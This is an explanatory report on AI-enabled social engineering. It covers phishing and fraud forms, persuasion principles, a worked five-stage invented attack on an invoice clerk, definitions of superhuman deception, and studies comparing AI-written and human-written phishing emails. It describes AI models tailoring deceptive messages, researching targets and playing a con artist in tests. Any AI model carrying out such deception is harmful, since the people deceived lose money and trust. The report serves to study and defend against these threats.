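# AI-enabled social engineering: human-level and superhuman deception and its threat to digital, economic and political security

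## What social engineering is and where AI enters it

Social engineering is the practice of getting people to hand over money, information or access by deceiving or manipulating them. Examples include a burglar who phones the front desk posing as a repairman and a fraudster who spends two months befriending a widower online. Several definitions under *social engineering* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The definition in NIST's current digital identity guidelines also covers unauthorised access and fraud, and it includes the attacker's method of associating with the victim to win their trust.

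Attackers target people because people are often easier to get past than machines. In *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy*, Khadka, Ullah and colleagues (2024) attribute this to improvements in technical defence, which have left humans as the weakest link. They cite the hacker Kevin Mitnick, who observed that a company can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on firewalls and encryption and waste it all if one trusted employee does what a caller asks.

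### The main forms

Phishing is social engineering through messages made to look as if they come from a trusted sender. In the typical case, according to NIST's *phishing* entry, the perpetrator uses an email or website to pose as a legitimate business or reputable person, usually to collect passwords or bank details. The perpetrator sends the same message to thousands of people and needs only a few to respond.

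Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person or a small group. Khadka and colleagues describe the 2019 case of the Australian National University, where attackers first targeted a senior member of staff. They used what they learned to prepare further messages, and after four rounds they reached the systems that held personnel, financial and student records. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, gives two better-known examples. North Korean hackers deceived Sony executives in 2014, and Russian hackers used spear phishing to get into the private email account of the chair of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign.

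Voice phishing deceives the victim through a telephone call or voice message, which leaves less time to think. In business email compromise, an attacker poses as an executive, colleague or supplier and asks a firm to make or redirect a payment. These emails often contain only a plausible instruction, with no malicious link or attachment, so spam filters have little to detect.

The slowest form is the confidence scam. Its most costly modern variety is romance baiting, in which the fraudster builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Criminals coined the older name, "pig butchering", and INTERPOL's *Words matter* argues for dropping it because it dehumanises victims and may deter them from reporting. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put reported American losses in 2025 at $8.6 billion for investment fraud of all kinds and $3 billion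 for business email compromise.

### Cialdini's principles

Attackers and the researchers who study them borrow their vocabulary from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who identified six tendencies that make people agree to requests. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (van der Heijden and Allodi, 2019) defines each tendency and matches it to phrases from real phishing emails, roughly as follows.

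| Principle | The tendency | Typical use in a fraudulent message |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | People feel they must repay a favour | The sender claims to be working hard to protect the reader's account |
| Consistency | People act in line with earlier commitments | The sender recalls terms and conditions that the reader once accepted |
| Social proof | People follow what others do | The sender mentions that every customer has to verify again |
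| Authority | People obey those who can command or punish | An executive's name and title stand at the foot of the message |
| Liking | People agree to what friends, or people like them, ask | The sender adopts a warm and caring tone |
| Scarcity | People value what is about to run out | The sender sets a deadline of 48 hours before the account closes |

More recent lists, such as the one in London Business School's *influence the ultimate business skill*, add unity, a sense of shared identity, as a seventh principle.

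A single fraud can use several of these at once. *Business Email Compromise (BEC) and Cyberpsychology* (2020) applies the list to a real case. Emails to an employee from a supposed executive, complete with electronic signature, supplied the authority. The task also involved working with an outside lawyer from a well-known international firm, a second respectable party who supplied the social proof.

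Advertisers and employers also use these principles, as van der Heijden and Allodi point out, so their presence cannot separate an honest message from a dishonest one. For example, a dentist's reminder that only two appointments remain this month relies on scarcity and may be true. The reminder is persuasion, which covers any way of changing someone's beliefs or actions. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing or exploiting the person's judgement, and deception when it works by causing false beliefs.

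Researchers also disagree about which principle is most effective. In the survey by Khadka and colleagues, one study found that social proof was, while others ranked authority, consistency and reciprocity highest and social proof near the bottom. The principles that attackers use also vary between samples and over time. Van der Heijden and Allodi scored more than 80,000 phishing emails that customers of a large European financial organisation had reported in 2018. In the median email, scarcity scored highest from February to July and consistency scored highest from October to December. Liking scored zero in both periods, although an earlier study of other emails had found it the most common principle. The principles are therefore useful for describing fraudulent messages, but they are a poor guide to whether an untested message will work.

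### How a language model is made

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers build it in two broad steps. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Hazell notes how much ability this simple objective has produced. A model that can write a polite letter from a supplier can also write a fake one, so nobody has to teach it to write phishing emails. In post-training, the developers shape how the model behaves, often by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring answers more likely. When the scores derive from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use it, among other things, to make models refuse harmful requests. Post-training can also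 make a model more persuasive. Refusal is only a trained tendency, and in 2023 Hazell got past the refusals of then-current models with little effort. Voice and image models learn in a comparable way from recordings and pictures, and some can imitate a particular person.

### One attack in five stages

Researchers divide an attack into different numbers of stages. Hazell uses three (collect, contact, compromise), *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) uses four, and a 2014 scheme described in *Security in IS and social engineering* (2024) uses six, beginning with the choice of a goal. Five stages are enough to follow an ordinary, invented case. A fraudster tries to steal a payment from a furniture importer with sixty employees, where a clerk named Hanne pays the invoices.

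The fraudster starts by choosing a target. An attack is worth making when the chance of success, multiplied by the likely takings, exceeds the cost of preparing it. If Hanne's import firm offers a one per cent chance of €20,000, the expected gain is €200. That may not cover a day or two of skilled preparation, so a fraudster who works by hand will pursue somebody richer. Hazell makes the general argument that, because wealth and power are concentrated in few hands, an attacker who must work on each target individually will focus on the richest and most powerful. A language model that can sort through thousands of company websites and draft the messages cuts the cost per target to very little, which makes Hanne's firm worth attacking.

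The next step is reconnaissance, the collection of public information about a target before making contact. The importer's website names Hanne. A trade-fair post shows the director shaking hands with a Polish supplier, and the director's own page mentions a holiday in July. Each item is harmless by itself, and putting them together used to take a person's time. Language models condense this kind of scattered text well. In 2023 Hazell had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, turn the Wikipedia pages of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019 into short biographies. Language models could then use the biographies to write individual emails for a fraction of a cent each. The demonstration measured the price of tailored messages but did not test whether the politicians would have fallen for them.

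The fraudster now needs a pretext, the false story that explains who is writing and why. Here the story is that the Polish supplier has changed banks. A language model can suggest stories that fit the facts collected and write them in the target's language and in the tone of the trade. An image model can add a face for an invented employee. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Google's security firm Mandiant reported in August 2023 that attackers were using AI-generated profile photos and retouching them to hide where they came from.

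The attacker next makes contact and builds trust. Posing as a supplier, he first asks Hanne only to confirm a delivery date. She answers, he thanks her, and after a few friendly exchanges he is a familiar contact. *Beyond Data Privacy* describes how a language model could sustain such a dialogue, for instance by proposing a follow-up when the target hesitates or stops replying. A model can hold many more of these conversations at once than a human fraudster can, which matters most in long scams, where nearly all of the work is conversation.

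Finally, the fraudster asks Hanne to pay the open invoice to the new account before Friday. If she hesitates, a phone call may follow in what sounds like her director's voice. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports an FBI warning that criminals use voice clones, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, to authorise fraudulent transfers by telephone. The fraudster also needs a bank account to receive the money and a way to move it on before the bank freezes it, which no model's text or speech can supply. Hanne can stop the fraud by ringing the supplier on the number already in her files. Security staff call this out-of-band verification, which means checking a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply.

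Only the cost and quality of the work in this story are new. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) likewise argues that generative AI perfects fraud rather than inventing it, and finds that earlier research has concentrated on three of AI's contributions: realistic content, personal targeting and automation.

### The 2018 report and the kinds of security at stake

The concern is older than the models that could carry out most of these stages. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that criminals could use AI to break into computers, or to carry out social engineering, at "human or superhuman levels of performance". The paper had 26 authors from universities, AI companies and civil-society groups, and grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. It covered technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within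 five years.

Their central argument is that AI lets attackers tailor phishing messages and send them in bulk. Spear phishing works better than generic phishing, but each message takes skilled labour, so an attacker cannot send it to everyone. Generic phishing succeeds very rarely and makes a profit through volume. An AI system can combine tailoring with volume if it is both efficient, meaning that once trained it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, meaning that more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. It also makes these attacks possible for people who do not speak the target's language. The argument applies even to AI that is less capable than people. In the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the announcement of the report, Brundage expressed concern about AI capabilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless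 much more scalable than human labour". A more speculative part of the argument is that someone who never has to deal with the victim may feel less empathy and be more willing to attack.

When Brundage and colleagues made this forecast, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they added that an outsider could hardly tell an AI-written phishing email from a human one. In August 2023, Mandiant observed real attackers using generative AI, but rarely and without much expertise. The FBI's annual report on internet crime first gave AI-related complaints their own category in its 2025 edition, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*.

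Brundage and colleagues sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political security, and noted that the categories overlap. Physical security, which covers threats such as armed drones, has little to do with social engineering. They did not include economic security as a category. They treated criminals who deceive their victims as a digital threat and left out indirect effects of AI such as mass unemployment.

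*The Verification Crisis* (2026), a later survey of experts on AI-generated disinformation, separates financial threats from political, health and social ones because political threats are about persuasion and financial threats are about extraction. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a taxonomy compiled from earlier lists of AI risks, makes a similar distinction between influence on public opinion and cyberattacks, which it classes as different kinds of misuse. Hanne's case shows why the separation is useful. She loses her money even though she logs in with her own password, the bank carries out a valid instruction, and no computer system fails.

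Digital security is the protection of computer systems and their data. Brundage and colleagues define it by confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (the system works when its users need it). Social engineering threatens digital security when a deceived person gives away a password or lets an intruder in. Economic security is the protection of people, firms and public bodies from losing money through deception, and of the trust in payments and identities that ordinary business depends on. It does not include jobs lost to automation. Brundage and colleagues define political security as a society's ability to hold truthful, free and productive discussions about public matters and to carry out just policies legitimately. One attack can threaten more than one kind of security. For example, the hackers who deceived the chair of the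 Clinton campaign broke into an email account and caused political damage.

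## What human-level and superhuman would mean for a social engineer

The phrase "human or superhuman levels of performance", from the 2018 warning by Brundage and colleagues, can describe very different machines. For example, one might write a more convincing email than any living fraudster could, while another might write ordinary emails but produce a million of them in a morning. Whether either machine is human-level or superhuman depends on which ability one measures, which people one compares it with, and what counts as success.

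### The two levels

A system is human-level at a task if it succeeds at least as often as the median person skilled at that task under the same conditions. It is superhuman if it succeeds more often than every human. A system that outperforms 90% of skilled people is well above human level but not superhuman.

These definitions follow the scale for rating AI systems in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms all humans. The percentiles count only people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Likewise, a test of phishing should compare the system with people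 who know how to run a phishing campaign.

No experiment can include every human, so researchers can only show that a system beat the best people they tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) notes that matching the best score in a sample is a stronger test than reaching the 99th percentile, but that the uncertainty in that score is hard to quantify. The best of 2,000 people will usually outscore the best of 20, and one lucky result can determine the top score. Samples may also miss the most successful fraudsters, who have good reason not to volunteer for a study.

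Some developers have set the bar lower. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on its o1 model, defined "clear superhuman performance" in persuasion as scoring above the 95th percentile. OpenAI took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and asked human raters to score replies from its models and persuasive replies from people on a scale of 1 to 5. The "percentile" was the probability that a random AI reply would outscore a random human one, and OpenAI's models reached roughly 80 to 90 per cent.

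That figure is the share of pairings the models won, which can differ from the share of people they beat. Suppose that all human writers are equally good, that their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the model's scores have the same spread but average 1.2 points higher. The model then wins about 80 per cent of the pairings, even though its average is higher than every person's. The raters were also bystanders, so their scores show which argument looked persuasive, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

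A superhuman social engineer can still fail with most of its targets. If the best human fraudster deceives 20 of every 100 targets, a system that reliably deceives 25 is superhuman, even though it fails with the other 75. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about much stronger systems, expects them to convince most people of slightly outlandish things, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them, but does not expect them to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

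### What a machine can be better at

A machine can match or beat human attackers along at least six dimensions.

| Dimension | What to measure | What limits a human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Share of targets who do what the attacker wants | Skill and knowledge of the target |
| Number of targets | People approached in a given period | Working hours and staff |
| Speed | Time taken to prepare a message or answer one | Reading and typing |
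| Cost | Money and labour spent on each target | Wages |
| Persistence | How long the attacker can keep up a false identity | Fatigue, boredom and shame |
| Range | Languages and roles the attacker can manage convincingly | Education and experience |

An advantage on just one of these can make the machine worth using. Schneier on Security's *Where AI Provides Value*, an essay from June 2025, makes this argument about work in general and lists four possible advantages: speed, scale, scope (how many different things a system can do) and sophistication (how many factors it can take into account). A merely adequate system can replace a skilled person if it is fast enough or can work in millions of places at once. Passable text has always been enough for mass phishing, and the essay predicted that organisations would use AI where such text would do and keep human specialists for the best persuasive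 writing.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, points out that models do not face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from deceiving. A model could therefore persist in defending an immoral position where a person might baulk. Long exchanges also allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, according to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024).

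### Compared with whom

Average adults are the easiest human baseline to recruit. For tests of general intelligence, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is a weak baseline for fraud, since most adults have never tried to get a stranger to reveal a password.

The typical criminal is the most important benchmark for judging harm, because criminals are the people who would use the tool. If a fraudster writes clumsy English, a system that writes like an ordinary professional will improve his results even though an expert could do better. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes a similar point about hacking. The most skilled attackers will probably keep an edge for now, but AI reduces the skill, cost and time an attack takes, which gives average criminals an outsized advantage.

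Researchers can seldom recruit criminals, so they compare AI systems with trained experts, such as the security testers whom companies pay to deceive their staff. A system that matches these experts is probably better than the typical criminal, although testers, who must obey the law, may be less ruthless. A superhuman system would have to outperform the best human alive. That comparison also matters for the few very valuable targets on whom attackers would spend weeks of skilled work even without AI.

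The human and the AI also need to be tested under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues ask for identical instructions, response formats and access to tools. Morris and colleagues suggest that the choice of tools should reflect real life, for example by comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern driver assistance. By that reasoning, the human fraudster in an experiment should have a search engine and a stock of messages that have worked before, because a test without them would overstate how well the AI performs relative to real fraudsters.

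### What counts as success

Getting a click, changing an opinion, extracting a secret and obtaining a payment are different tasks, and a system can be good at one and poor at another. Suppose one message gets 30 per cent of recipients to click a link and 2 per cent of those to pay, while another gets 10 per cent to click and 10 per cent of those to pay. The first message gets three times as many clicks, but the second produces 10 victims per 1,000 recipients, compared with 6 for the first.

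Changing someone's opinion is even less like stealing from them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and measured actions as well as beliefs. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with the model or read information cards, rated their view again, and decided whether to make a commitment in principle and one with money. The results differed by topic and country, so success at changing opinions on policy is a poor guide to success at getting people to hand over money. The researchers also kept the stakes low because inflicting real harm on participants would be indefensible, and for the same reason no ethical experiment will measure how often a system can take someone's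 life savings.

Even when success is measured by payments, which system does better can depend on whether we count how often it gets paid or how much money it gets. OpenAI ran 1,000 simulated conversations in which o1 played a con artist and another model, GPT-4o, played someone who had just received $100. With its safety measures in place, o1 got a payment in 27 per cent of conversations but took only 4 per cent of the available money. Without them, it got paid slightly less often but took slightly more of the money, 5 per cent.

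### Three hard cases

Suppose a system writes tailored messages as well as an expert and sends them to a million people, while the expert can manage only 1,000. If both succeed with 2 per cent of their targets, the expert finds 20 victims and the system finds 20,000. The system is human-level in success per attempt and superhuman in number of targets, at least compared with one person. Its lead over a criminal organisation that employs thousands is smaller. Even at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, far below the expert's, the system would find 1,000 victims.

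A system that wins only because it writes faster is harder to classify. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat elite debaters in live text conversations, but only tied with coached ones when held to human speed and message length. If the extra material a faster system sends changes more people's minds, its success rate per attempt is higher, even though it is arguably no better at persuading.

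*Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, from a quality superintelligence, which does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. The fast writer has a speed advantage, and its value depends on the medium. The reader of an email never sees how long it took to write, so speed only lets the writer reach more targets. On the telephone, nobody can take in 300 words in a second, so much of the advantage should disappear.

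Morris and colleagues rate performance separately from generality, and count AlphaFold as superhuman at the single task of predicting protein structures. By the same standard, a system that excels in text but fails by phone could be a superhuman writer of fraudulent messages without being a superhuman social engineer. This limitation may do little to protect victims, because the attacker chooses the medium. He can keep to text, or let the system write the messages and make the calls himself. The system's weakness by phone helps only when the target insists on a conversation.

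### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion includes manipulation, which gets around or exploits a person's judgement, and deception, which causes false beliefs. Jones and Bergen add that a person must in principle be able to resist persuasion, so force does not count.

Hanne, the clerk who pays the furniture importer's invoices, could be persuaded, manipulated or deceived. If the real supplier truthfully tells her that paying by Friday earns a 2 per cent discount, he persuades her with a reason she can check. If he deliberately reminds her of a late payment last year that she is ashamed of, so that she will skip the second signature, he manipulates her, even though she believes nothing false. A fraudster who falsely tells her that the supplier has changed banks deceives her.

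*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition of deception that includes true statements and strategic omissions. The test is whether the speaker behaves as though the claim he promotes were true. A fraudster could ring Hanne's director with a trivial question and then write to Hanne, truthfully, that he had spoken to the director that morning. She would conclude that the director had approved the payment.

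Researchers commonly class deception as a special case of manipulation, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) does. The fit is slightly awkward, because a deceived person may reason correctly from a false premise. Akbulut and colleagues address this by treating misrepresentation as a way to bypass *informed* reasoning. Manipulation often works covertly, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), but El-Sayed and colleagues note a philosophical objection that it need not. The supplier who shames Hanne, for example, does so openly.

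Whether a model can intend to deceive is a separate question. Jones and Bergen avoid it by counting any output that causes false beliefs as deception. They reserve "strategic deception" for systems that mislead selectively, when instructions or rewards favour it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes invented evidence that a model can recognise as unsupported from invented evidence it takes to be real. This distinction matters to a developer who wants to correct the model, but not to Hanne, since the criminal supplies the intent.

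Real conversations mix these methods. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. This mixing limits what persuasion experiments can establish about fraud. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because participants may change their minds because of honest argument as well as manipulation. They also found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success. Evidence that an AI can persuade people with facts therefore does not establish that it can successfully impersonate a Polish supplier.

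### The threat argument

The case for expecting serious harm rests on four premises: AI matches experts at deceiving people, it cuts the cost per target, attackers adopt it, and defences do not keep pace. The first two can partly make up for each other. If each success brings in €1,000, an attack that costs €50 per target breaks even at a success rate of 5 per cent, while one that costs 50 cents breaks even at one success in 2,000 attempts. An AI that is mediocre at deception can therefore be profitable if it is cheap. If attackers do not adopt AI, however, the other three premises cannot make up for it.

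The best evidence that AI matches experts would come from a randomised trial. AI and skilled human deceivers would approach similar people with the same information and tools, and researchers would record disclosures or payments as well as clicks. If the humans consistently did better, that would refute the claim that the tested models match experts. A small trial that found "no significant difference" would be weak evidence either way. If experts succeed with 6 per cent of targets and AI with 5 per cent, researchers need about 8,000 targets in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

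The cost per target has to include the whole attack, including research, replies, false accounts and moving stolen money. If writing makes up a tenth of that cost, automating it saves at most a tenth. Comparing the full costs of similar campaigns run with and without AI would test whether AI makes attacks much cheaper. The savings would be small if people still had to check every message, or if most of the cost came from steps that AI cannot do.

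Laboratory results cannot show whether criminals have adopted AI. Morris and colleagues rate systems by potential rather than deployment, since legal and social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. Better evidence would come from seized computers, court records, AI companies' records of misuse and investigations of particular frauds. Ideally it would show what share of attacks used AI and whether those attacks earned more. A few striking cases show only that some criminals have begun using AI. Failure to spot AI in fraudulent messages is weak evidence that criminals aren't using it, because good AI text looks like human text. Evidence that criminals tried the tools and went back to their old methods would be stronger. *Where AI Provides Value* suggests why some might: AI helps little when speed, scale, scope and sophistication are not the bottleneck, so a gang that is short of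 bank accounts gains little from better emails.

Defenders can use AI too, and Schneier (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* that it could upend the attacker's long-standing advantage on the internet. A rising success rate against people with up-to-date protection would support the premise that defences are falling behind. Rising losses alone would not, because they can also result from more attempts or better reporting. A growing share of AI-assisted fraud would not either, because it may only replace fraud that people used to commit by hand. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that AI's added effect is negligible, either because models do not improve on the best human messages or because AI-written arguments on opposing sides cancel out. Arguments are more likely to cancel out in an election than in a fraud, where usually only one side is writing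 to the victim. The premise would be wrong if attempts multiplied while losses stayed flat, or if most firms adopted checks that work however convincing the message is, such as Hanne's call to the number already in her files.

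## Phishing emails written by AI and by human experts

Phishing emails come closer than any other form of social engineering to allowing the randomised trial described above. Researchers can send harmless ones to real people, some written by a model and some by a person, and count the clicks. In the tests so far, AI-written emails consistently got clicks, and tailoring them cost a few cents each. Results differ on whether AI does as well as a skilled human. In the test that gave both sides the same information, the human did clearly better than the AI, though the models were small.

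### Early tests

In 2016, years before ChatGPT, John Seymour and Philip Tully of the security firm ZeroFOX presented a program that automated spear phishing on Twitter. It picked up topics from a user's recent posts, generated a short message about them and added a link. Twitter suited the text generators of the time because its users were accustomed to short, clumsy sentences. Emails were much harder to generate because they have to make sense for a hundred words or more.

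In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent each of 112 people at a university one of four versions of an email offering a Starbucks gift card. The first was an existing phishing email, used as the control. GPT-4 wrote the second. The researchers wrote the third by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message look credible, fit the recipient's circumstances and work the way the recipient expects. The fourth combined GPT-4 with those rules.

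The control email got clicks from 19–28% of recipients, GPT-4's from 30–44%, the handwritten one from 69–79% and the combination from 43–81%. The lower figure in each range counts all recipients, while the higher one excludes those who neither clicked nor answered a later survey, since they may never have looked at the email.

The human method clearly beat GPT-4, but the comparison was unfair to GPT-4. The handwritten email named the recipient's university and GPT-4's did not, though a small change to the instructions would have made GPT-4 include it. Each group received only one email text, so the test compared four particular emails more than the four methods used to write them.

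### The 2024 test

In the follow-up, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that used AI to research targets as well as write to them. GPT-4o did the research and, in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The paper came out in February 2026, but both models date from 2024.

The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Participants stated their affiliation and field of work. They expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would track their clicks. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups.

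| Group | Author of the email | Content | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Unknown spammer, with edits by the researchers | A research workshop, the same for everyone | 12% |
| Human expert | The researchers | A research collaboration with a deadline, the same for everyone apart from the name | 54% |
| AI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tailored to the recipient's own projects and interests | 54% |
| AI with human help | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with corrections by the researchers | Tailored in the same way | 56% |

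For the two AI groups, the tool searched the web for each participant, usually read two to five sources, and summarized them in a profile. Claude then wrote an email from the profile, following instructions that drew on the V-Triad and Cialdini's principles. The profile was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. In another 8% the tool found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% the profile described someone else. Knowing each participant's affiliation and field made the search easier. An attacker with a staff directory would also have this information, but one with only a list of names would not.

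Human help added very little. The researchers corrected the profile in 8% of cases and the text in 48%, usually by changing a few words. The percentages imply 14 clicks in each AI group, so the assisted emails had a higher click rate only because their group had one fewer person.

Using the AI tool with human checking cut the labour per target by 92%. Two of the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets, which took roughly 34 minutes per target, including about 23 for research and 10 for writing the email. Checking and correcting the AI's work took under 3 minutes per target. The fully automated version needed no human time for individual targets and cost about four cents per email. The manual estimate is based on only four targets, but the saving would still be substantial even if the true manual time were only ten minutes.

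### How close AI came to the experts

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, described the AI emails as performing "350% better than the control group". That figure compares the AI emails' 54% click-through rate with 12% for recycled spam. Emails written by human experts also reached 54%, so the AI matched the experts but did not beat them. The gap between 54% and 12% therefore shows that a well-made, relevant email works much better than spam, whoever writes it.

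That tie is imprecise because each group had only about 25 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of about 28 percentage points for the experts to a lead of about 27 for the AI. The researchers would have needed about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. They chose their sample size to detect large effects, such as the difference between a good phishing email and spam.

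The AI also had more information about its targets. Its emails could mention a person's latest projects and collaborators, while the experts' email relied on everyone in the group studying or working at a university. Among people who explained their reaction, about 40% in the AI groups said the personal detail made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

In a later survey, *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written using details about them. When the model had only their workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. When it also had their name, job, responsibilities, a coworker and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%. The participants knew the emails were fake, so these figures measure stated intentions, not clicks. Still, the difference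 suggests that experts with the AI's profiles would have done better than 54%.

More personal detail doesn't always make a phishing email more convincing. In the same survey, about a third of the remarks that judged personalisation favourably or unfavourably were unfavourable, usually because a detail did not match the person's real work. Participants were also suspicious of emailed requests that would normally come through Teams, by phone or through an internal website. A model that has only someone's web page to draw on may have details of their projects but no information about how their office works.

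A formatting error may have helped the experts in the 2024 test. In 11 of their 24 emails, it turned the last 25 words into part of the link, creating a block of clickable text several lines long. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). If the error attracted clicks, perhaps by making the link more noticeable, the experts' click rate without it would have been closer to 38%, below the AI's. But with only 24 people, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The unequal information probably favoured the AI, and the data cannot show whether that or the formatting error had the larger effect.

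The human experts were the researchers themselves, including Arun Vishwanath, whose V-Triad guided the writing. They knew a great deal about phishing, but they wrote one email for the whole group and did not study recipients individually, which someone attacking a valuable target would do. The result fits the claim that 2024 models were human-level at getting clicks from academics, but it is not evidence that they were superhuman.

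### Larger tests on employees

Tests inside organisations can involve thousands of people who did not volunteer for a study. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared emails written by language models with emails written by professional communications staff, in a test on about 9,000 university employees. Lateral phishing emails pose as messages from inside the recipient's organisation. The AI emails worked as well as the human ones and in some cases better. Communications staff are skilled writers but not necessarily skilled deceivers, so they are a weaker benchmark than phishing experts.

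The best-known claim that AI has overtaken experts comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) compares AI with the company's red team, the staff who write simulated attacks for its customers. In March 2023, 2.9% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails and 4.2% on human-written ones, so AI did 31% worse. By November 2024 the rates were 2.1% for AI and 2.3% for humans. In March 2025 AI was ahead, with 2.78% against 2.25%, which the company reports as 24% better.

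The three rounds tested different things. The first, which Hoxhunt (2023) ran on more than 53,000 users, gave ChatGPT and the human testers the same single prompt. The later rounds used a purpose-built AI agent that had each user's role and country and sent 70,000 emails per round. The agent also improved attacks that humans had written, so some of its success may be due to the human writers.

Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) notes that the click rate for human-written emails nearly halved over the two years, while the rate for AI emails never regained its 2023 level. Much of AI's relative gain over the whole period therefore came from the fall in clicks on human-written emails, perhaps because Hoxhunt's customers had learned to recognise them. From November 2024 to March 2025, however, the AI rate rose by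 about a third while the human rate barely changed, which looks like real improvement in the AI emails. AI's final lead was roughly one extra click per 190 emails. Hoxhunt sells the agent it tested, and its report does not give the number of human-written emails sent in the last two rounds.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, testing 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular security training. Given only email addresses, the AI system searched the web, summarised what it found about each person, chose a suitable invented sender and wrote the message. For 100 randomly chosen employees, a senior security researcher did the same job by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing. The researcher had the same web sources and list of invented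 senders as the AI.

The human's emails got clicks from 24.2% of recipients and the AI's from 10.0%. Only 99 of the human's emails arrived, but even the low end of the plausible range for their click rate, about 17%, is well above the AI's rate. Generic emails had much lower click rates, 4.1% for a human-written password warning and 3.7% for a survey invitation by GPT-4o. Both generic emails went to large groups, but comparing only one email of each kind is weak evidence about human and AI writers in general.

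Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the Berlin institute behind the study, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Part of the difference in click rates between personalised and generic emails comes from differences between the recipients. The personalised emails went to people with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. When the researchers sent the generic AI email to about 300 people with public information, between 5.6% and 7.6% clicked, depending on how much information there was. Among similar people, personalisation therefore raised the click rate by roughly half.

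More information about the target did not make the AI's emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of them, compared with 12.7% for those with the shortest. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details, whereas with short profiles they kept to the few facts they had. People with many pages about themselves online may also be more wary, although they responded to the generic emails only slightly less often.

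This test's results probably differ from the 2024 test's because in Braunschweig the human had as much information as the AI, and the AI was weaker. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own computer, partly to protect employees' privacy and partly because a careful attacker might avoid online services that could keep records. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial with volunteers. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than any of these, so the human lead in Braunschweig doesn't show that experts are still ahead. The university had warned its staff of a coming phishing exercise, which probably lowered every click rate, and had exempted the emails from its spam filter, which would raise the rates compared with a real attack.

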